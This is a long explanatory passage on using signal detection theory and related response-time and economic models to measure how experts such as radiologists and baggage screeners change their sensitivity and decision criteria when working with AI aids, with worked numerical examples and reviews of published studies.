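The reader's attention may also change while the aid is on. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment in which people seemed to have one ROC curve when an alert was present and another when it was not, perhaps because they looked more carefully at cases with an alert. In an older experiment they describe, people listened for a faint sound while a light signalled when the sound was likely. When the light was highly reliable, people seemed to listen less closely, even though the sound alone was a better guide than the light. A low d' within the piles may therefore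 reflect inattention that ends when the aid is off, so only unaided answers can show whether the reader has lost skill.

### How well could the reader use the aid?

A team d' of 2.13 is well above the reader's 1.50 but barely above the aid's own 2.07. Researchers therefore compare aided performance with what various strategies for using the aid would achieve, given the person's unaided d' and the aid's d'.

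The most efficient strategy requires the aid to report how strong its evidence is instead of a bare yes or no. In optimal weighting, the person averages the two strengths of evidence and gives each a weight proportional to its source's d'. If the errors are independent, the team's d' is

√(own d'² + aid's d'²).

With equal weights it is (own d' + aid's d') / √2, which is only slightly lower unless the two differ greatly in skill.

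Other strategies use only the aid's verdict. In "best decides", the person or the aid, whichever has the higher d', makes every decision. In "either says yes", the team answers no only if both do. In the coin-flip strategy, the person settles each disagreement at random, so the team's hit and false-alarm rates are the averages of the person's and the aid's. Probability matching is similar, except that the person sides with the aid as often as the aid is right on average. If the aid is 85% reliable, the person sides with it in 85% of disagreements.

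Bartlett and McCarley tested these strategies in three experiments with 113 people recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged whether each image had more orange or blue dots, and the more common colour made up about 52% of the dots. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The aid had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time, as participants learned from the instructions. In the first and third experiments, it also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. In the third, participants scored points for correct answers.

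For each strategy, the table shows the d' it would yield for the reader in the worked example and how far its predicted d' was above or below the d' people achieved in the three experiments combined.

| Strategy | Team d' in the worked example | Prediction minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 2.56 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 2.53 | +0.92 |
| Best contingent cutoffs | 2.32 | +0.69 |
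| Either says yes | 2.23 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | 2.07 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | 1.98 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | 1.77 | −0.27 |

(Anyone who checks these strategies against Bartlett and McCarley's archived manuscript will find misprints there. The formula for optimal weighting lacks its squares, the one for c has a minus sign where a plus belongs, and the team false-alarm rate has a wrong weight.)

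The aid raised d' by 0.54 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.67. But the participants' average rates correspond to about 84% correct answers alone and 90% with the aid, so most of them would have done better to copy the aid every time. Seeing the strength of evidence apparently didn't help them further. People who saw it gained 0.48 and 0.58 in d' in the two experiments that displayed it, and people who saw only the verdict gained 0.55. Even a simple rule, such as deferring to the aid only when the number was high, would have made some use of it.

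Bartlett and McCarley then fitted the contingent cutoff model to the answers. The estimated cutoffs averaged −0.54 after one verdict and +0.60 after the other, whereas the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. People moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, like the reader in the second row of the earlier table. Psychologists call this under-adjustment "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list similar results from earlier experiments, several of them in quality control and military target detection.

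Probability matching came closest to the observed d', so a designer can use it to estimate roughly how well people will do with a new aid. But it describes the participants' behavior poorly. If they had given way in 93% of disagreements, as probability matching implies, their cutoffs would have been far more extreme.

### Why better aids leave more unused

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants. Aided performance was below the best possible level throughout. It fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, which is when people most needed to rely on the aid.

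The formula for the distance between the two cutoffs helps to explain this. For a reader with a d' of 1.5 and an aid that is right on 85% of both kinds of case, the best distance is 2.3. It rises to 3.9 if the aid is right 95% of the time, or to 4.6 if a harder task halves the reader's d' to 0.75 with the aid still at 85%. A person who shifts by about the same amount in all three situations therefore falls further short of the best distance as the aid improves or the task gets harder. In the experiment, people failed to increase their reliance enough when either factor changed, which supports this account.

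The inefficiency found with coloured dots also appears in more realistic tasks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. People aided by a facial recognition system did worse than the system alone, and their results were closest to the least efficient strategies. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people used the aid even less efficiently than in earlier work with abstract images. Determining whether practising experts use AI this inefficiently requires reader studies and clinical data.

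However, people tend to give too much weight to worthless aids, according to Meyer and Kuchar. In one simulated factory task, participants kept responding to a warning light that had no relation to the state of the machine. So an expert may rely too little on a good AI and too much on a bad one without having a general preference for or against machines.

### Other strategies that produce the same shift

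A more lenient criterion after the aid's "yes" and a stricter one after its "no" fit the contingent cutoff model, but they don't prove it. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy in which people tend to agree with the aid will produce this pattern.

Suppose the same reader, with a d' of 1.5, never moves the cutoff but copies the aid on a random 40% of cases. Among cases the aid marks "yes", the hit rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.77 = 0.86, and the false-alarm rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.23 = 0.54. These rates give a c of −0.59, almost the same as for a reader who moved the cutoff halfway.

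The reader who shifts the cutoff has a d' of 1.5 within each pile and a team d' of 2.13. The reader who copies the aid has a d' of only 1.0 within each pile and a team d' of 1.71, because copying ignores the reader's own evidence on 40% of cases. Relying more on the aid would help both readers, but the copier's team d' cannot exceed the aid's own 2.07, while the other reader's can reach 2.32.

The two explanations are harder to tell apart with real data. In the dot experiments, a model in which people defer at random when they disagree with the aid fitted as well as one with contingent cutoffs. Bartlett and McCarley prefer contingent cutoffs because the random model fitted only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, which they find implausible. They suggest that a better test is how confident people are when they overrule the aid. People who shift a cutoff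 should overrule it mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas people who defer at random should overrule it equally often at any level of confidence.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the two accounts in a task with numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their cutoff on some trials and defer to the aid on others. Cutoffs calculated from aided answers are therefore best taken as a summary of how much an expert follows the aid, not as evidence of how they do so.

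### Telling good advice from bad

Some researchers apply signal detection theory to the advice instead of the case. Correct advice is the signal, so accepting it is a hit and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. A high d' means the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and a positive c means the person is reluctant to accept advice in general.

This matches a common definition of appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Switching to a correct answer is a hit, and staying with a wrong one is a miss. Switching to a wrong answer, known as over-reliance, is a false alarm, and staying with a correct one is a correct rejection.

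These values of d' and c are not comparable with those for cases. Suppose the reader in the worked example first answers alone with a neutral criterion, then sees the aid's verdict and applies the contingent cutoff to the same evidence:

| Shift after the aid's verdict | Correct opposing advice accepted | Incorrect opposing advice accepted | d' for advice | c for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the best shift | 59% | 27% | 0.86 | 0.20 |
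| The best shift | 88% | 56% | 1.01 | −0.65 |

The reader's d' for cases is 1.5 in both rows, so a higher d' for advice doesn't show that the reader has become more skilled at the task. In the second row, the reader uses the aid as well as possible and still accepts more than half of its wrong objections. When this reader and this aid disagree, the aid is right 62% of the time, so the reader should overrule it only with strong evidence. Counting every such acceptance as over-reliance would treat the best use of the aid as a mistake.

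*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets this way, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying bowel growths, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time when it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when it was incorrect.

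These averages give a d' for advice of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to take either. By these figures, they ended up right in about 52% of the disagreements, but would have been right in 62% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. In 16 further conditions in which people also saw explanations of the AI's answer, neither d' nor c changed in a consistent direction.

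The reluctance may be somewhat overstated. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched by comparing the two groups. They set the acceptance rate to zero for any case where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, or where the calculated rate exceeded 100%. Both rules lower the average acceptance of correct and incorrect advice. In the bowel datasets, the same doctors answered twice, at least two weeks apart, so they would have changed some answers even without advice.

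Berger and colleagues also tested having a person and the AI answer separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. The second person doesn't see the AI's answer, so no one has to judge advice. Using existing unaided answers, they calculated that this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right and 53% of those in which it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 for people who saw the advice. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of advice to both poor discrimination and too little reliance, but on these averages, nearly all of the tie-breakers' advantage comes from siding with the AI more often.

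## Response-time and economic models of the same question

Several changes in an expert can cause the same fall in c. The AI may have led the expert to expect a yes before looking, made ambiguous shadows look more suspicious, or changed how bad the expert thinks a miss would be. Signal detection theory can't separate these causes because the only data it uses from the expert are the answers. It also requires knowing the truth about both positive and negative cases, or about a fair sample of both. Psychologists have added response times to the analysis, and economists have added experts' stated probabilities and random assignment of cases.

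### The diffusion decision model

The diffusion decision model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes how people make quick yes-or-no decisions. In this model, an expert adds up noisy evidence over time, answering yes if the total reaches an upper boundary and no if it reaches a lower one.

The start point is the total before any evidence has come in. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves, upward for most positive cases and downward for most negative ones. The boundary separation is the distance between the two boundaries, so it determines how much evidence the expert wants before answering. If the boundaries lie at 0 and a, the start point is r, the drift rate is v and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

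probability of yes = (1 − e^(−2vr)) / (1 − e^(−2va)).

An expert with boundaries at 0 and 2, a start point of 1, and drift rates of 0.8 for positive cases and −0.8 for negative ones is right on 83% of both kinds. This expert could become biased towards yes in either of two ways. A response bias moves the start point up to 1.3, so every case begins closer to a yes. A stimulus evaluation bias leaves the start point at 1 but adds 0.37 to both drift rates, because the expert reads the same evidence as more favourable to yes.

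| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Seconds for hits | Seconds for misses | Seconds for false alarms | Seconds for correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.92 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Response bias | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.89 | −0.41 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stimulus evaluation bias | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.89 | −0.41 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

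(The times leave out the moment it takes to see the image and press a key.)

The two biases produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, so signal detection theory gives the same criterion shift for both, about as large as the lenient reader's. But a response bias makes every yes fast and every no slow, while with a stimulus evaluation bias, response time depends on the case instead of the answer, so false alarms are slow.

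d' depends on the boundary separation. If the unbiased expert hurries and the separation shrinks from 2 to 1.4, d' falls from 1.92 to 1.37, a slightly larger drop than the weaker reader's. The expert still gathers evidence at the same rate but stops looking sooner. The average decision time falls from 0.83 to 0.44 seconds, and an analyst who had recorded decision times would notice the change.

### Blast cells and the two biases

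Trueblood (2019), in *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making*, describes the usual interpretation of prevalence effects, which is that prevalence doesn't change how people perceive the images because it moves the criterion but not d'. That conclusion doesn't follow if a change in perception can itself look like a criterion shift. In *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, Trueblood tested this by simulating answers from the diffusion model with one of two biases at a time, then fitting signal detection theory to them, and found that each bias moved the criterion. *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021) makes the same criticism of signal detection theory.

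To find out which bias people have, Trueblood and colleagues asked them whether single white blood cells were blasts. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In another, 57 students saw 50% blasts at first and then either 10% or 90%. In the third, 19 medical laboratory professionals saw blocks with 50% and 90% blasts. A neural network estimated the log odds that each image showed a blast, and the model set the drift rate to a constant plus a multiple of these log odds. If the constant changes with the prevalence of blasts, that is a stimulus evaluation bias.

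Students mainly showed a response bias, meaning they leaned towards the more common answer before looking. Professionals mainly showed a stimulus evaluation bias, so the high prevalence of blasts seems to have changed how they read the cells. This result is surprising, but it comes from only 19 people, and they saw blasts at 50% and 90% prevalence, whereas cancer in screening is rare. Trueblood also reports a correction that combined each person's answers to similar images. In the 50% blocks of the first experiment, it raised the students' accuracy from 69% to as much as 74% but lowered the professionals' from 90% to 84%. Trueblood suggests that students make more random errors and professionals more systematic ones. However, the professionals had much less room to improve, and at 50% prevalence there should be little prevalence bias to correct.

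An AI verdict shown before the image resembles the cue in an earlier experiment with the same kind of cells. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) gave pathologists and novices a cue about the probable answer, and both groups developed a response bias. If AI advice works the same way, the shift should disappear when the AI is off, and a verdict shown only after a first answer should not affect that answer. A stimulus evaluation bias could last longer, because an expert who has learned to see certain shadows as suspicious after months of AI flags may keep doing so without the AI.

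Advice to take more time would also affect the two biases differently. If both biased experts in the table widen their boundaries from 2 to 3 with their biases unchanged, c moves from −0.41 to −0.29 for the expert with the response bias, because the same head start matters less when the boundaries are farther apart. For the other expert, c moves to −0.55, because the biased reading continues for as long as the expert looks.

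Time pressure has the opposite effect on the boundaries. When Trueblood and colleagues gave 18 pathologists and 35 students one second per image, both groups did worse, and in the model, narrower boundaries largely explained the decline. AI can create such pressure by raising workloads. Trueblood gives the example of laboratory technicians whose permitted workload rose from 100 to 200 slides a day if they used a system called ThinPrep. A fall in d' after such a change could result from haste rather than lost skill.

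The diffusion model needs many quick decisions from each person. Each professional judged 800 images in the main task, far more than in most reader studies, and took a few seconds at most for each. A radiologist who spends minutes on a case also searches the image, consults the patient's history and compares several findings, so a single running total of evidence describes that work less well. The model suits cell classification and perhaps baggage screening better than mammography.

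### Skill and threshold when the truth is partly hidden

Economists have mostly studied decisions that experts made at work, where nobody checks every answer. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used millions of chest X-rays from US veterans' hospitals to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. They counted a miss when a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient was diagnosed with it within the next ten days. They could not observe false alarms, which is the reverse of the problem in cancer screening, where misses are hard to observe.

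The method works because patients within a hospital go to whichever radiologist is on duty. If that makes the patients comparable, all the radiologists there face the same prevalence, S. Let Y be the share of patients a radiologist diagnoses and M the share whose pneumonia the radiologist misses. The radiologist then finds S − M true cases, and the remaining diagnoses are false alarms, which gives

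hit rate = 1 − M/S

false-alarm rate = (Y + M − S) / (1 − S).

Only S is unknown, and it is the same for everyone. Some conclusions don't require it. Readers with equal skill share one ROC curve, so those who say yes more often must miss fewer cancers. The lenient reader in the running example fits this pattern, but at 5% prevalence the weaker reader says yes more often than the baseline reader and also misses more cancers. A lower cutoff alone can't produce both, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

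Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found this pattern among the radiologists, where those who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the share of patients whose pneumonia is missed from 0.2% to 1.8%. In their full model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. The average radiologist behaves as if a miss were roughly seven times as bad as a false alarm.

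The harm of a missed case explains why less skilled radiologists might diagnose more. Suppose the baseline reader's d' falls to 1.60 but the reader weighs errors and prevalence as before, so β stays at 1.60. At 5% prevalence, yes answers rise from 135 to about 165 per 1,000, because a reader who sees less clearly has to call more cases positive to avoid harmful misses. Yet c rises slightly, from 0.22 to 0.29. A hospital that saw only the extra positives might conclude that AI had made the reader lenient and ask for a stricter cutoff, when the reader was responding sensibly to a loss of skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu conclude that improving skill would do more good than imposing one diagnostic guideline on everyone.

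The main objection is that radiologists may not see comparable patients. If difficult cases go to certain radiologists, those radiologists will appear less skilled. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu compared patients' characteristics across radiologists and repeated the analysis in hospitals where assignment looked closest to random, but the radiologists' patients could still differ in ways the records don't show. A deferral model that sorts cases changes S, which rules out a before-and-after comparison. A hospital using this method should instead randomly assign cases to readers with and without AI.

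The definition of a miss is also imperfect. Some patients develop pneumonia after the X-ray, which the model allows for, and others seek care elsewhere. A cautious written report might lead another doctor to find the disease later, even when the radiologist's formal answer was no.

Calculating S exactly requires assumptions about the shape of the evidence, but comparisons between readers depend less on those assumptions than the absolute values do. If an analyst assumed a prevalence of 4% or 6% in the running example instead of 5%, they would estimate the baseline reader's d' at 1.90 or 2.31, respectively. The gap between the baseline and weaker readers would be 0.54 or 0.52, almost the same as the true gap.

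Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that this approach recovers averages over a population, not the truth about each case. It can therefore show that a group of readers has changed, but it can't supply the case-by-case answers a deferral model needs for training.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz instead asked radiologists reading chest X-rays to give a probability for each condition and decide whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. In the August 2026 version of their paper, 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The average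 opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient once, but 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. A second group of 35 read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. Data from these two groups can be used to compare the probabilities that one radiologist gave for the same patient under different conditions.

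The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the correct answer. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%. Seeing the predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

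To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists update their beliefs:

log odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × own log odds without AI.

Odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is for a positive case than for a negative one. The weight d is unrelated to d'. A perfect reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

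Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 25%, and the AI then predicts 40%. About 15% of the cases in the experiment were positive, so a prediction of 40% is evidence for the condition even though it is below 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to 35%. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which makes follow-up worthwhile above 33%, so the radiologist now recommends follow-up. If the AI's prediction was based only on the same faint shadow the radiologist had already seen, the probability should have stayed at 25%.

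The data support this mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by what the AI added to them. In the 25% of assessments where treating the AI as independent should still help, the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on the probability scale. In the 22% where it should push the radiologist in the wrong direction, the error rose by 0.042. In the rest, where the mechanism's prediction was ambiguous, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their share of assessments, these effects nearly cancel, which explains why the average error barely changed overall.

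The evidence for underweighting is less secure than the evidence for ignoring overlap. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often conditions were present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. Both are well below 1, but with these weights radiologists hardly favour their own evidence over the AI's. The model in which radiologists ignore overlap still fitted best.

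The AI's lead over the radiologists also depends on who defines the correct answer. The AI beat only 43% of the radiologists when the standard was the consensus of the other participants, who had the clinical history but no AI. That standard may favour people who make the same mistakes as their colleagues. The finding that AI brought no average improvement depends less on the choice of standard, since the estimated effects under the alternatives ranged from a very small benefit to a modest harm.

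The effect of AI varied widely among radiologists, and 48% did improve with it. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which analysed 140 radiologists from this project, found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict who would benefit.

### How the two errors appear in signal detection

A plain signal detection analysis of aided answers would detect both errors but label them differently. In one example, a reader has a d' of 1.5 and uses an AI that has a d' of 2.07 and shows the strength of its evidence. The reader's evidence and the AI's correlate at 0.5 among cases of the same kind, prevalence is 15%, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. A reader who underweights the AI's evidence gives it a weight of 0.3, close to the ratio of 0.26 to 0.88.

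| Use of the AI | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Best use | 0.72 | 0.06 | 2.14 | 0.49 |
| Underweights the AI | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| Ignores the overlap | 0.76 | 0.08 | 2.11 | 0.34 |
| Both errors | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 0.55 |

Underweighting appears mainly as a shortfall in sensitivity. It also leaves the criterion c too strict, because a reader with weaker evidence needs more of it to overcome the low prevalence. An analysis with contingent cutoffs would show the same error as cutoffs that move too little.

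Ignoring the overlap hardly affects d'. The reader still ranks the cases almost as well as possible, but is too confident because they count the shared evidence twice. This excess confidence moves c towards zero. The best c here is positive, so the shift makes the reader too lenient. If prevalence were high or misses were far more harmful than false alarms, the best c would be negative and the same error would make the reader look too strict.

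With both errors, the effects on c partly cancel. An analyst who compared the first and last rows would see d' rise by 0.37 and c fall by 0.14, and might report a useful tool that made its reader slightly more lenient. Nothing in the two rates would reveal that the reader had misused the AI in two ways. The corrected weights of 0.60 and 0.64 give a different picture again: d' would be 2.10 and c 0.22, so nearly all the shortfall would lie in the criterion. (The example is kinder than the experiment, in which the average radiologist gained nothing.)

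Better training in how to combine the two sources might fix these errors, but the experiment didn't test this. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, without such training, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

### Choosing a model by the data available

Signal detection theory requires the least data from each expert and is the natural first analysis when the correct answers are known. Another model is worth adding when its results would change what the hospital does next, such as whether it hides the AI's verdict until the expert has given a first answer or reduces the expert's workload.

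| Data available | Model | What it can separate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers, with the truth for all cases or a random sample | Signal detection theory | Criterion and sensitivity | Normal distributions with a known ratio of widths |
| The same, plus the AI's verdict on each case | Contingent cutoffs | The expert's own skill and the pull of the AI | The expert's and the AI's errors are independent |
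| Hundreds of quick answers per expert, with times and the truth | Diffusion decision model | Response bias, stimulus evaluation bias and haste | The recorded time is mostly time spent deciding |
| Routine answers from many readers, with misses that later come to light | Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's model | Skill and the perceived cost of errors | Readers receive comparable patients |
| Probabilities for the same cases with and without AI, plus the AI's predictions and the truth | Agarwal and colleagues' updating model | Underweighting the AI and ignoring overlap | Unaided probabilities capture what the reader saw |

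## What studies of experts working with AI have found

When experts can see an AI's output, their criterion usually moves, while their d' tends to stay the same or rise. It is much less clear whether they become less skilled at working without the AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers counted detections but not false alarms. Where a study reports only rates, the values of d' and c below are approximations calculated from its averages.

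### With the AI in view

Twenty radiologists who read 1,163 cases with an AI from the Australian company Harrison.ai became better at telling cases apart (d' rose). Their decision criterion (c) also became more lenient, and their false-positive rate went up. *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* reports these results from a reanalysis of the 2021 study, using hierarchical signal detection models that estimate d' and c for each radiologist and for each of 127 kinds of finding.

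The criterion (c) fell by more than better discrimination (d') alone would explain, because the false-alarm rate rose. If that rate had stayed constant, as in Lee and colleagues' study, c would have fallen by only half the gain in d'. The gain in d' includes whatever the AI contributed.

Airport screeners with an aid became more lenient but not measurably better or worse at the task. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students new to the task. Each person judged 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group could switch on an aid that put a red frame around either the whole bag or the suspicious item. The aid was 75% reliable. It never missed a weapon, but it flagged some harmless bags and sometimes framed the wrong item in bags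 that did contain a weapon.

| Group | d' | c | Implied hit rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without aid | 2.29 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Screeners with aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Students without aid | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Students with aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

(In their discussion, Chavaillaz and colleagues write that people with the aid had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but their own values of d' and c imply more of both.)

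For the screeners, c fell by 0.26, about two thirds of the lenient reader's shift. The published standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.46 to −0.06 for this change and about −0.18 to 0.26 for the change in d'. The d' interval rules out a loss as large as the weaker reader's while the aid is available, and it also rules out a large gain. A large gain was possible because the aid never missed a weapon, so a screener could have safely passed every bag it called clear. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail, and 3 of the 15 screeners who had it never used it.

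The students gained 0.34 in d'. Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that novices benefit more than experts. This is plausible, but the difference between the two groups' gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The criterion shifted by about the same amount in both groups.

The direction of such a shift may depend on the aid's own criterion. An aid that flags every weapon and some harmless bags is lenient, and both groups became more lenient when using it. In the Karolinska study the AI was strict, and the radiologists became stricter. Anyone who sometimes defers to an aid will move towards its criterion, so a hospital could reverse the shift in its radiologists by changing the AI's alert threshold.

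### Recommendations and the claim about expertise

In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people recruited online in the UK looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no AI. Three groups saw an AI recommendation, one with nothing else, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. GPT-4 had generated the AI's answers in advance, and 70% of them were right.

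Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, one with an explanation by 0.34, and one with exploration tools by 0.21. The groups did not differ significantly in d' or overall accuracy. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because an evaluation based on accuracy would not detect it. But the baseline c in their model was 1.16, which is very strict, so the recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold. Whether the shift is harmful depends on how serious each of the two types of error is.

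Benk and Miller also conclude that people who explore evidence without a recommendation keep the same threshold as people without AI. The data are less clear, because c was 0.09 lower in that group than in the group without AI, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.03, which overlaps the interval of −0.31 to −0.07 for a recommendation alone.

The sample does not support Benk and Miller's claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices. All the participants were lay people, and the "experts" were those who knew more about the task. Benk and Miller list a study of expert populations as future work. The result they cite, that task knowledge had no effect on the criterion, means only that knowledgeable people were about as strict as others on average. Showing equal susceptibility would require comparing how far recommendations moved the criterion at different levels of knowledge.

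The baggage study comes closer to such a test, since it included experts and found similar shifts in screeners and students. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes a mammography study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of expertise perform worse. Experts seem to be susceptible, based on these two studies rather than the word puzzles.

### Older detection software

Concerns about how software affects readers predate current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, came into wide use in the United States at an estimated cost of over $400 million a year. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites several studies in which CAD did little to improve cancer detection, including work by Fenton and colleagues. One reason is that developers typically tested the software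 on image sets in which cancer was common, and readers behave differently when it is rare.

Fenton and colleagues' 2007 study reported a lower area under the ROC curve (AUC) with the software. The AUC can fall even when recall rates differ mainly in criterion, not skill. This is because d' and c are calculated from a single cutoff, the decision to call a woman back, whereas the AUC depends on how readers rate cases on both sides of that cutoff. For example, if marks on harmless spots lead readers to rate many healthy women as "probably normal" instead of "certainly normal", the AUC can fall without any extra recalls.

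The recall rates and the AUC can also come from different comparisons. Recall rates before and after a clinic buys the software compare the clinic with itself, while comparing AUC between clinics with and without the software also captures any other differences between those clinics. An analyst should therefore check that the AUC and the recall rates cover the same readers and cases before interpreting a lower AUC as lost skill.

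### When the AI is wrong

When a reader misses a cancer that the AI also missed, the AI may have misled the reader, or the cancer may have been hard to see. To distinguish these explanations, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the English breast screening programme judge the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI, made by Lunit, marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

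The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median hit rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. On the wrongly marked healthy women, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the false-alarm rate fell.

| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (14 cancers) | 0.71 | 0.39 |
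| False-alarm rate (14 healthy women) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| d' | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| c | −0.68 | 0.00 |

On these cases the readers did worse than chance even without the AI. They called back 79% of the healthy women, presumably because whatever had misled the AI also looked suspicious to people. With the AI, d' fell further, but the criterion changed more, becoming stricter by 0.68.

### Why sorting cases by AI errors imitates a loss of skill

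A low d' on the AI's errors says little about skill, because the sorting itself changes d'. The cause is the contingent cutoff.

Suppose a reader lowers the cutoff by an amount s when the aid says yes and raises it by s when the aid says no. The cases on which the aid is right consist of positive cases judged with the lenient cutoff and negative cases judged with the strict one. Both make the reader look better, so

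d' when the aid is right = own d' + 2s.

The cases on which the aid is wrong consist of positive cases judged with the strict cutoff and negative cases judged with the lenient one, so

d' when the aid is wrong = own d' − 2s.

The reader in the earlier worked example has a d' of 1.5 and uses an aid with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. The best threshold shift for this reader is 1.16 in each direction.

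| Cases included | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, without the aid | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.5 |
| Aid right | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| Aid wrong | 0.34 | 0.66 | −0.8 |

This reader has lost no skill and is using the aid as well as possible, but an analyst who looked only at the aid's errors would see d' fall from 1.5 to −0.8. Sorting cases by the aid's verdict, as described earlier, avoids this false drop because the reader applies the same cutoff to every case in a group.

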